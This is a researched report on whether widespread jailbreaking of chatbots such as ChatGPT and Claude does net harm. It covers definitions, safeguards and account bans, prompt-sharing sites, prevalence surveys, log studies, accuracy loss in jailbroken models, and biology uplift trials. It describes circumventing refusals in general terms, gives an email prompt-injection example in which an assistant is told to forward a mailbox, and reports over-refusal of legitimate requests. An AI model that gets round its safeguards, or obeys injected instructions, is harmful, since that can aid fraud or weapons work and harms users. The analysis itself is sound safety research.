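# Does widespread jailbreaking of chatbots do more harm than good, and can that be measured?

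## What is jailbreaking, and what would it mean for it to have a net cost?

Jailbreaking a chatbot means deliberately writing prompts that get it to produce something its restrictions are meant to prevent. This report is about general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, which answer most requests and refuse the rest. Users have worked around these refusals since the week ChatGPT came out, some for amusement, some to finish ordinary work, and a few to hurt someone. It is hard to say whether jailbreaking does more harm than good, partly because the question is ambiguous even before considering the evidence. There are several sensible baselines for measuring the harm, and people use "jailbreaking" for acts that have little in common apart from technique.

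### How a chatbot comes to refuse

Each chatbot is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Before the company adds anything else, the model would continue either a recipe for soup or a recipe for explosives. Chatbots refuse requests because the company then adds safeguards: refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and action against accounts.

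All of them start from a written policy. At Anthropic, a Safeguards team writes the usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with Claude, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). The team then works with the staff who fine-tune the model (train it further to shape how it behaves) so that Claude learns to decline requests for, say, malicious code or fraudulent text. OpenAI likewise trains ChatGPT to refuse "instructions, tactics, or planning that could meaningfully enable violence" while still discussing violence as history, news or fiction, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Training gives the model a tendency to refuse rather than a rule to look up, and that tendency can fail when a user words a request in a way the training did not cover.

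Anthropic filters conversations with classifiers, which are separate Claude models that each check for one kind of violation while the main model talks to the user. When a classifier flags a violation, Anthropic can give the main model extra instructions to steer its reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply.

Jailbreakers can also lose their accounts. OpenAI's automated systems flag suspicious activity, trained reviewers read it in context, and the company may cut off the user's access. According to its help pages, attempts to bypass safeguards can lead to a warning, and OpenAI may close the account if violations continue. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 bans (Anthropic, 2025). *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, a post on a site for software developers, relays a figure of 1.45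 million bans for the second half of the year. Both totals cover every sort of violation, so estimating the number of jailbreakers requires surveys.

The company decides nearly all of this. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, and sets the boundaries. Developers who build products on the models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct the work within whatever room remains. OpenAI calls this a chain of command. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it argues that if models instead chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be left "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That may be true, but someone still has to set the outer boundaries, and users have no vote on them. Users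 can appeal against a ban and, in a few fields, apply for looser filters. Anthropic has such programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

The safeguards also block some harmless or legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal. The companies know this happens, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* tells users that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

### What counts as jailbreaking

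The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives a definition similar to the one above in its glossary of attacks on AI systems. It defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", where "direct" means that the attacker is the system's primary user. Jailbreaks differ from three related things.

People most often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the latter as an attack in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, plants instructions in material that the model will read. For example, an assistant that sorts someone's email might open a stranger's message containing an order to forward the whole mailbox. The user is the victim and gains nothing, so neither the benefits of jailbreaking nor the argument from users' freedom applies. However, people use the terms inconsistently.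 The programmer Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing people say "prompt injection" when they were talking about jailbreaking, and NIST has an entry for "direct prompt injection", in which the user is the attacker.

Rephrasing a request after a mistaken refusal is not jailbreaking in the strict sense. A nurse who asks about overdose thresholds, is refused, and then explains that she works on a ward is supplying the context that made her request acceptable all along. But mistaken and intended refusals look alike from the outside, and people use the same tools to get past both. Metz (2023) reports in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* that Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, once used a jailbreak prompt to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. Unless OpenAI meant to stop sports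 forecasts, Riedl got past a mistaken refusal and did not jailbreak the model in the strict sense. Any count of jailbreak prompt use will include cases like his, which will make the practice look more benign than it would under the strict definition.

The last related practice is running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Someone who runs such a model on their own machine faces no company filter, has no account to lose, and can train the refusals away, which NIST lists separately as "fine-tuning circumvention". Some open models rarely refused to begin with. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked Dolly, an early open model, questions from thirteen forbidden categories, and it complied about 86 percent of the time without a jailbreak. Using such a model is not jailbreaking, but it affects the net cost of jailbreaking because a determined person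 could do it instead.

### A novelist, a dare and an attacker

Even on the strict definition, the acts differ greatly in moral weight. Suppose a chatbot keeps refusing to write a novelist's chapter in which a man beats his brother nearly to death. Anthropic forbids users to "promote, trivialize, or glorify graphic violence", which a serious novel need not do, so on a fair reading the refusal is a mistake and the novelist who keeps trying wrongs nobody. If the same novelist gets Claude to write an explicit sex scene, that is jailbreaking in the full sense, because Anthropic prohibits depictions of sex acts outright. Yet it is hard to name anyone whom a scene between two invented adults would injure.

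A bored user who tries to jailbreak a chatbot mostly wants to see whether it can be done. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student in 2023, told Metz that getting an answer the chatbot had refused to give felt "like you just unlocked that next level". Such a user may have no use for the answer. Any harm probably comes from what the user does next, such as posting the successful prompt where thousands can copy it.

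A would-be attacker has a use for the answer and intends harm from the start. The harm added by the jailbreak depends on how much further the chatbot took him than a search engine or a library would have.

It is often impossible to tell these people apart by what they type. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gives the example of phishing emails, the fake messages criminals use to trick people into handing over passwords. A security company may want a batch of them to train its detection software, and a scammer may want the same batch to send, so any restriction has to apply to both.

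### From release day to the prompt collections

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a day or so, users were sharing ways around its refusals on social media, and within a week some reported that the first tricks no longer worked. The term "jailbreaking" came from phones, where it meant removing a maker's restrictions from a device such as an iPhone to add one's own apps. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society traced the attitude behind it back to the hobbyists who began hacking the phone system in the 1950s. She told Metz that most of what she saw in early 2023 seemed to her to be "playful hacker behavior", though she thought people could also use it for less playful purposes.

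Early in 2023 Albert opened a website, Jailbreak Chat, where visitors could submit prompts, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. He also started a newsletter that he said had several thousand followers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from it, but would warn, suspend or ban those who kept prodding the models with prompts that broke its policies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reposted one of Albert's jailbreaks and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason for releasing the models. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) OpenAI's current rules are much less welcoming. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid both "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". Anthropic bans jailbreaking without its prior authorization, but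 runs a bounty program for people who want to test its defences with permission.

The best record of the first year comes from Shen and colleagues, who collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, on the chat platform Discord, on prompt websites and in open datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreak prompts, mostly from the sharers' own labels. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than a hundred days and shared an average of nine each. Far more people followed jailbreaking than shared jailbreaks, and one Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months. From September 2023 the sharing moved from Reddit and Discord to dedicated prompt websites, which supplied about three quarters or more of the new jailbreaks in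 each later month.

OpenAI took steps to block jailbreak prompts. When the researchers tested the ChatGPT version of 6 November 2023, about 71 percent of the prompts they had collected worked less than a tenth of the time, though small changes of wording restored much of the effectiveness of the best ones. By then, one highly effective prompt had been online for over 240 days. These figures describe publicly posted prompts, not how often people used them or for what purpose.

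### One act, one habit, millions of users

Whether a single jailbreak is harmful depends on who is using it and what they ask for. Jailbreaks by the novelist and the bored user are usually harmless.

The question can also be about one person's habit of jailbreaking, which has effects that the separate attempts lack. OpenAI notes that a message may seem harmless on its own while the pattern across a long conversation, or several conversations, suggests something worse. Anthropic summarizes users' interactions to catch misuse that is visible only in aggregate. The consequences for the user also change with repetition, since a first violation may bring a warning and repeated violations may lead to a closed account.

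The question is about jailbreaking as a practice that very large numbers of people take part in. Multiplying the effect of one typical jailbreak by the number of jailbreaks gives a wrong estimate of the total effect, for several reasons.

One person's jailbreak can affect other people's. When one of Shen's 28 persistent authors improves a prompt and posts it, jailbreaking becomes easier for everyone who reads it later, so a small number of people may account for a large share of the total effect. Some effects also shrink with repetition. The company learns something useful when someone first finds and reports a flaw, but nothing new once thousands of people have exploited it. Likewise, a chatbot does little extra damage by giving one more user a text that is already all over the internet.

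Companies are also more likely to notice a trick and tighten their filters when thousands of people use it. The stricter filters may then block the nurse's overdose question, even though she never jailbroke anything. An effect like this, on people other than the jailbreaker and any direct victim, is called a spillover. Spillovers can also be good, as when hobbyists expose a flaw and the company fixes it before a criminal finds it.

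Rare disasters can also add to the total harm. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one jailbreak in ten million contributes to a serious crime. A researcher who reads a thousand jailbreaks will almost certainly find no such case, but a population that produces a hundred million a month will, on average, have ten such crimes a month. Multiplying the average harm per jailbreak by the number of jailbreaks does work in this case, provided that the average includes the rare disasters. People who call jailbreaking harmless are thinking of ordinary cases, and nobody can work out the true average from those.

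### Compared with what?

The net cost of jailbreaking is everything people lose because of it minus everything they gain from it, counting jailbreakers, their victims and everyone else it affects. If the gains are larger, the net cost is negative and jailbreaking does more good than harm. Even before this definition is turned into a formula, it is hard to decide which losses and gains happen because of jailbreaking.

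The marginal harm of jailbreaking is the harm that occurs with it minus the harm that would have occurred without it. If a scammer uses a jailbroken chatbot to write fifty phishing emails, but would otherwise have written fifty equally good ones by hand, the marginal harm is close to zero, however much the victims lost. If he would have written only five, or given up, the marginal harm is most or all of the damage. Gains should be measured the same way. If a jailbroken chatbot writes a scene that a novelist would otherwise have finished herself by evening, she has gained an afternoon, which is worth much less than the scene.

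"Otherwise" must refer to a specific baseline, the alternative to which we compare a world of widespread jailbreaking. There are three candidates.

The first is a world with no jailbreaking, where chatbots refuse as they do now and nobody gets around them. Most people who worry about misuse seem to have this one in mind. But its effects depend on why nobody jailbreaks. If the safeguards have become unbreakable, users can't get around mistaken refusals either, and the novelist can't get her scene. If users have stopped trying, companies might feel able to relax their filters, and she may get it just by asking.

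If the baseline is today's amount of jailbreaking, the comparison is between the present and a world with more or less of it. This is the useful comparison for a company deciding whether to spend another million on filters, or a forum deciding whether to host prompts, because neither can eliminate jailbreaking. It also requires different evidence, about what the next jailbreakers would be like. They may well be more casual than the people who were already jailbreaking chatbots in 2023.

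The third baseline is a world with no restrictions, where there is nothing to jailbreak. Compared with that world, the novelist gains nothing from jailbreaking, because she could have had her scene just by asking, and she loses the time she spent getting past the refusal. But restrictions that determined people can break may still stop a lazy or impulsive attacker, which counts as harm avoided. Someone who says refusals are pointless because anybody can get around them is using this third baseline, while someone who says jailbreakers endanger the public is usually using the first. Both could be right about the facts and still disagree about whether jailbreaking has a net cost.

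## How many people jailbreak chatbots, and why?

The net harm of jailbreaking depends on how many people do it and why, whichever baseline one chooses. The most direct evidence comes from a UK survey reported in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025). Grosse and Ebert ran it in June and July 2024 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They screened 3,270 adults who closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, and found that 1,166 (36 percent) used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 1,043 filled out the main questionnaire. Grosse and Ebert excluded 137 who failed a quality check, turned out not to use chatbots or finished in less than half the usual time, which left 906 people, nearly all of them ChatGPT users.

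Grosse and Ebert left the word "jailbreak" out of their questions, since people can do it without knowing the term. They first asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused an answer or a task. Of the 834 people whose answers they report, 483 said never, 186 said once and 165 said more than once. They then asked those who had met a refusal how they had noticed it, and whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot output "something it intentionally refused to at first". In response, 114 people said they had tried once, 117 had tried more than once, and 107 had not tried. Finally, they asked the 231 who had tried for their reasons.

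Those 231 people are 28 percent of the 834 who answered the question about refusals, but 25 percent of all 906. Grosse and Ebert use both figures, writing "a fourth" in the abstract and 28 percent in the results. The higher figure is right for the whole sample if the 72 people who didn't answer resemble the rest, and the lower one if none of them had ever tried. Both are shares of weekly users, who were about a third of the people screened. The survey therefore implies that around 9 percent of UK adults were weekly users who had tried to get past a refusal, not counting less frequent users who had done so.

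The rate among people who had met a refusal may be more useful. Of those 351 people, 231, or about two thirds, had tried to get past it. Most of those who had never tried had never met a refusal. So the prevalence of jailbreaking probably depends a good deal on how often chatbots refuse, and a company that tightens its filters may end up with more customers who count as having "tried jailbreaking".

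### What the British figure includes

The question about getting past refusals is broad. A nurse who explains that she works on a ward and asks again would answer yes, and so would someone who pastes in a long jailbreak prompt from a website. One respondent wrote that the chatbot had misread the request and that they were "doing nothing wrong". Another was writing a book with a gory scene, a real case similar to that of the novelist in the previous section.

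Some of the reported refusals may have been technical errors or limits on what the chatbot could do. When Grosse and Ebert asked how people had noticed a refusal, 47 said that the chatbot gave an error, and 25 wrote in that it had told them it could not do the task or give the reply. A message that a chatbot can't open a file can sound much like a refusal to discuss poisons. Three volunteers who tested a draft of the questionnaire found the jailbreaking questions unclear. The researchers reworded them, but users still had to judge for themselves what a chatbot had refused "intentionally".

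The survey also covers only attempts. Grosse and Ebert did not ask whether an attempt worked or what it was about, and the frequency options were "once" and "frequently", with nothing in between.

Other flaws lower the figure. Someone who begins every chat with a ready-made jailbreak may never see a refusal, and would then have skipped the question about getting past one. People forget small things they did months ago, and some won't admit to an embarrassing request even in an anonymous survey. But the broad wording probably has the largest effect, so the share of people who knowingly got around a restriction the company meant to impose is likely to be well below a quarter. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most of these cases better than "jailbreaking".

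### Two million logged conversations

Logs of real conversations show jailbreak attempts without relying on anyone's memory or candour. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) pooled 2,224,629 conversations from six public datasets. It classed 110,229 of them (about 5 percent) as jailbreak attempts, and 36,288 of those attempts (about a third) as successful.

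However, they measured toxicity, meaning roughly how insulting, obscene or threatening a text is, rather than jailbreaking in the sense used here. If software scored the user's side of a conversation above 0.5 for toxicity, they counted an attempt, and if the chatbot's side also scored above 0.5, they counted a success. They ignored users' intent on the grounds that nobody can measure it reliably in data like these. That is a fair point, but toxicity is a poor substitute for intent. A polite question about growing a dangerous germ scores low and counts as a normal conversation, even if the chatbot answers in full. A user who asks for an obscene limerick and gets one has "successfully jailbroken" the chatbot, even if no rule forbade it.

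Anger alone can also push a conversation over the threshold. If a user curses at a chatbot for botching a spreadsheet and gets a polite apology, the exchange fits Creo and colleagues' definition of a failed jailbreak. The company Searchable analyzed millions of messages and found that about a third of American users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot, as Cawley (2026) reports in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*. According to 葉 (2026), in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, just over half of the hostile messages came after the chatbot had ignored an instruction, made a mistake or misunderstood the request, and only 8 percent came after a refusal or a lecture.

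The choice of logs is also a problem. Two of the six datasets come from hacking contests at the DEF CON security conference, where organizers invited people to make chatbots misbehave. A third comes from ShareGPT, a site that encouraged users to post their "wildest" ChatGPT conversations. The contest logs make up only 3.5 percent of the total, but attempts are so rare that these logs could still affect the result. If a third of the contest conversations were toxic (a made-up figure), they would supply nearly a quarter of all the attempts in the study. However, Creo and colleagues read a sample from these three datasets and found mostly ordinary questions or harmless experimenting. The 5 percent is therefore a fair measure of how often people used foul or threatening language in these six collections, but the share of ordinary chats that involve jailbreaking could be well above or well below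 it.

The study is more informative about change over time, because a crude measure can still show a trend if its errors stay consistent. Only one dataset, WildChat, has dates and covers a long enough period. The toxicity of its users' messages hardly changed from month to month, but the toxicity of the chatbot's replies fell in June 2023 and stayed down. Creo and colleagues measure such changes on a scale from −1 to 1 and treat anything smaller than 0.15 as negligible. The June drop was 0.22, and no other month's change reached 0.15. They attribute the drop to OpenAI's updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models behind WildChat.

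They conclude from this that chatbots are becoming safer over time and that there is no escalating arms race. One drop in one dataset is weak evidence for this, especially since a model can become more polite without becoming less willing to help with something dangerous. It is more interesting that users neither visibly gave up nor became more aggressive when the chatbot became less likely to reply in kind.

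Creo and colleagues also compared the language of jailbreak attempts with that of normal conversations, using a dozen measures such as length, vocabulary and how easily a computer can compress the text. They found almost no difference, and they suggest that there is a limit to how elaborate ordinary users' jailbreaks get. Their method makes this result less surprising, since conversations picked out for rudeness will include many that are ordinary in every other way. But there is other evidence that jailbreaking takes little expertise. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) describes a user study with 92 participants in which people with no training in computing also succeeded, though those who thought they knew more about jailbreaking tended to do better.

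### Curiosity, fun and wanting the answer

In the British survey, 129 people said they wanted to explore the chatbot's capabilities or limits, 121 did it for entertainment, and 120 wanted the information. People could give more than one reason, and 65 gave two of these while 38 gave all three. (The paper lists 191 people as giving only one, but that can't be right because the total would then be 294 rather than 231. Subtracting the other two groups from 231 leaves 128.) About a third of the men in the sample had tried to get past a refusal, compared with a sixth of the women, but the reasons did not differ significantly by gender or age.

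The 120 who wanted information are the hardest to interpret, because someone with a malicious use for it would presumably tick the same box as the nurse. An unknown share of this group had run into over-refusal and would have no reason to jailbreak a chatbot that made fewer mistakes. The people who were exploring or having fun had less at stake in the answer, which fits Albert's description of the pleasure of unlocking the next level.

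Inie and colleagues describe that pleasure in much more detail. In December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, they interviewed 28 people who were making language models misbehave. They started with the people most active in public discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The group included researchers, software engineers, an artist and an inventory worker at a weed farm.

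Most did it in their own time, because they enjoyed it. One described a "trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two. Another wanted a fight scene between Tom Bombadil and Drax, but got a story in which the two talked about their feelings and hugged, and liked that better. Some played games with a fixed goal, such as getting the model to explain how to raise the dead, and one had challenged friends and family to join in. Several people did it partly for the audience. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result.

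Many of the interviewees also had a serious purpose. They worried about misinformation, automated hacking or leaks of private data, and thought the public should know how easily the safeguards failed. One wanted to show people that OpenAI did not have its models under control, even if its chief executive believed it did. Others hoped the hobby would lead to a job.

None of the 28 admitted to wanting to hurt anyone, but we can't infer from this how common malice is. Inie and colleagues recruited people who shared their tricks openly, acknowledged that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them, and made the absence of malice part of their definition of the activity. They wanted to map the range of motives, so they avoided counting how many people held each view. The interviews are good evidence that someone can spend whole evenings jailbreaking with no use for the output, but they can't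 show what share of jailbreakers does this. All 28 were also enthusiasts, whereas many of the Britons in the survey had tried jailbreaking once.

People behave differently again with a chatbot that is built for company. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *RICoTA*, worked with 609 conversations that South Korean users had held with Luda, a social chatbot with the persona of a female college student. Luda became popular in early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out, and its makers took it offline for a long overhaul after users got it to produce hate speech. The users had posted the conversations themselves, as screenshots, on a forum for fans. Three Korean speakers labelled the purpose of each one:

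| Purpose of the conversation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Casual talk, no test | 300 | 49% |
| Technical tests | 109 | 18% |
| Raising social issues to see the reaction | 70 | 11% |
| "Taming" the chatbot, often sexually | 59 | 10% |
| Hate speech or sexual harassment | 51 | 8% |
| Trying to extract private information | 20 | 3% |

Almost half of the posted conversations with Luda involved no test of any kind, even though people tend to post the chats they find remarkable. Among those that did, sexual taming and harassment were about as common as technical tests. Neither taming nor harassment has an obvious counterpart among the motives in the British survey, so these users would have had to choose "entertainment" or write in an answer. Luda was a companion, not a general-purpose assistant, so these proportions don't carry over to ChatGPT or Claude, but they do show that the mix of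 motives depends on the kind of chatbot.

The Korean data also show how hard it is to tell a user's purpose from a transcript. The three labellers agreed only moderately, and Choi and colleagues dropped 30 further conversations on which the labellers had not agreed at all. Given the same conversations and the titles of users' posts, GPT-4 chose the same purpose as the human labellers only 38 percent of the time, and it often labelled as a test what people had labelled as small talk. Today's models would probably do better. But even a very good model can't be checked against a firm standard if people who speak the language and know the forum disagree about a user's purpose.

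### What has changed since 2024

The British survey is more than two years old, and the number of chatbot users has grown a great deal since. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), finds that more Americans are using chatbots. Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* gives the share as half of all adults, up from 33 percent in the summer of 2024, when Grosse and Ebert were collecting their answers. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a higher figure: 65 percent of US adults surveyed in May 2026 said they had used a language model in the past week, compared with 52 percent in early 2025. The large gap between these two 2026 surveys on how many people use chatbots is a reason not to rely heavily on any one survey's answer about jailbreaking.

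No later survey seems to have repeated the British question, and it is hard to guess what one would find. In 2024, people who rated themselves as skilled with chatbots were more likely to have tried to get past a refusal, which suggests that people who have started using chatbots since then would do it less. But both very new and very long-standing users did it more than those in between. Chatbots have also changed since then, and so has how often they refuse.

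The companies' newer figures still do not show how many people jailbreak chatbots. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous half-year, but this isn't evidence that jailbreaking rose as much. The total was 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 and then fell by more than a third, so it fluctuates for reasons that have little to do with how users in general behave. It also includes bans for breaking the rules on which countries may use Claude.

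Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with people. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains that resellers get around this with large networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts, and resellers replace the accounts that Anthropic bans. A few hundred networks of that size would account for millions of bans even if none of their users had tried to jailbreak Claude. Many people who do jailbreak never lose an account, because the company gives them a warning or does not notice.

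### Users, conversations and intentions

In the survey, a quarter of users had tried a jailbreak, and in the logs, 5 percent of all conversations contained one. Even if both figures were exactly right, neither could be worked out from the other. Suppose 1,000 users each have 200 conversations a year, or 200,000 in total. If 250 of them try a jailbreak once, a quarter of users have tried it, but only one conversation in 800 contains one. If 200 of them try it once and the other 50 do it in every conversation, a quarter of users have still tried it, but the share of conversations rises to about 5 percent. The prompt collections of 2023 had a small core of persistent authors, so the second pattern may be closer to the truth.

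The share of users or conversations with a harmful purpose has to be measured separately. Either pattern in the example could occur if every jailbreaker were a bored student, or if the 50 regulars were fraudsters. Jailbreaking can also cause harm without malice, as when a user in despair gets past a refusal to discuss methods of suicide.

The share of people who have ever tried jailbreaking is the least useful of these figures for estimating harm, because it counts a single attempt in 2023 the same as a daily habit. An estimate needs the number of successful jailbreaks over a fixed period, broken down by purpose. One can then multiply the number in each group by the harm that a jailbreak of that kind adds. The result depends heavily on the breakdown. Suppose people make ten million successful jailbreaks a month. If one in a hundred serves a harmful purpose, that is 100,000 harmful jailbreaks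 a month, compared with 100 if the rate is one in 100,000. The surveys, logs and interviews don't rule out either rate.

One public number suggests that the gravest requests are rare. Hundreds of users have asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or build biological weapons since the summer of 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarized in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Gizmodo reports that 44 percent of US adults, or over 100 million people, use ChatGPT. Even compared with American users alone, hundreds of people is fewer than ten per million. If even a tenth of those Americans have ever tried to get past a refusal, they outnumber the users who asked about such weapons by more than ten thousand to one.

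That ratio is only a rough guide. Asking is not the same as jailbreaking, some of those who asked may have been students or thriller writers, and the total includes only the requests that somebody noticed. It also leaves out more common kinds of misuse, such as fraud and harassment. OpenAI already scans its users' conversations for violations, so it could produce a far better count than any outside researcher can.

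## What does a jailbreak add to what a person could do anyway?

A dangerous answer from a chatbot leads to harm only if it is correct, the person who asked for it can use it, and someone with the means and the will acts on it. The jailbreak adds to that harm only if the answer is also better than what the person who asked could have got from a search engine, a textbook or an unrestricted model.

Each condition rules out some of the cases that met the one before. As an invented example, suppose people use jailbreaks to get 10,000 dangerous answers from chatbots in a month. If 80 percent are correct and the people asking can use a quarter of those, 2,000 usable answers remain. If a fifth of these are better than what people could find elsewhere, 400 remain. If one person in a hundred then acts, the month's jailbreaks lead to four harmful acts that would otherwise have failed or never happened.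 If one in ten acts, the total is 40. Nobody has good figures for all four rates.

The rates also depend on each other. Someone who can spot a mistake in a chemistry answer has probably studied chemistry and needs the chatbot less. A beginner has more to gain, but is more likely to follow a wrong answer and to fail at the practical work. So we can't simply multiply the share of correct answers from one group of people by the share of competent users from another.

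### How good are the answers?

Checking whether a jailbroken answer about, say, explosives is correct takes an expert, and even an expert who finds a mistake can't tell whether the jailbreak caused it or the model never knew the right answer. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse maths and biology questions, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers.

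Their questions included 1,000 word problems from primary-school maths, 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions, and some competition maths. They used three sizes of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and either instructed it to refuse a subject or trained it on examples of refusals. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku already refused requests that sounded dangerous, so they rewrote the word problems to involve, for example, adding up bombs instead of apples, and it refused 93 percent of them. The strange wording might have confused Claude even without a jailbreak, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that Claude could solve in that form.

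The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's accuracy that disappears:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

Normal accuracy is what the model scores before anyone makes it refuse. Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the jailbroken model answered, so the tax does not reflect how often a jailbreak works. The middle-sized Llama normally solved 93.9 percent of the word problems. The worst jailbreak had a tax of 91 percent, so the model solved only about 8 percent of the problems it answered.

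Across eight methods, the tax, or loss of accuracy, ranged from almost nothing to 92 percent. How often a method got the model to answer did not predict whether the answers were right. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the highest tax was 26 percent. Some methods barely reduced accuracy, so the training and instructions that made the models refuse can't have destroyed what they knew. The tax was no higher on harder maths problems, and it was no lower for the largest Llama model than for the smallest.

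This range matters more than any average for estimating harm. A skilled attacker can compare methods and keep one that reduces the model's accuracy only slightly. A beginner who copies a prompt from a forum has no correct answers to check against, and a bad answer can look just like a good one. In one example from Nikolić and colleagues, a jailbroken model explained its working in detail but arrived at 7 when the answer was 20.

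Jailbreaks also seem to degrade models' answers less than they used to. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper that Anthropic released in May, found that the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy on harmless biology questions when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking effort, lost only 7.7 percent. The objection that jailbroken models give poor answers therefore applies mostly to older and smaller models.

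Studies that use real harmful requests usually rely on another AI model to judge the answers, and these judges both flag harmless answers and miss harmful ones. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares their verdicts with people's on 596 answers. About one in six of the answers flagged as harmful by a judge trained for the task were ones people had judged harmless. Three ordinary chat models used as judges caught only between 6 and 65 percent of the harmful answers.

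### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Even a correct answer matters only if it changes what someone can do. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. They usually measure it by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing how well they do. Two such trials in biology came out in 2026, and their results seem at first to disagree.

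Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran their trial in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet but no AI tools. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

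The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models more than doubling it.

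This result is weak evidence that models don't help, because the trial was too small for such hard tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned it expecting 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to finish. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

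Partial progress is more informative. In growing cells, the second of the five tasks, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached the step. Pooling all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that access to AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and the estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5 percent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less reliable than the one they had planned. Still, the result is consistent with the other signs of a modest benefit, and it makes a very large one unlikely for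 these models and users.

Over the eight weeks, people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people who had AI became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. In one task, people with AI asked for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often got technical details wrong.

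### Novices with questions to answer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on tasks done entirely on computers. Ten had mostly studied subjects such as English, psychology or film. Over two months, these ten answered sets of biology questions, with models for one question and only the internet for the next. The other 47 had a technical background and could program. They usually did one longer task each, with or without models. The longest task allowed 13 hours.

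Novices got about 5 percent of the answers right without models and over 17 percent with them, so they were about three and a half times as accurate with models. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and this gives a larger number than comparing the chances themselves.

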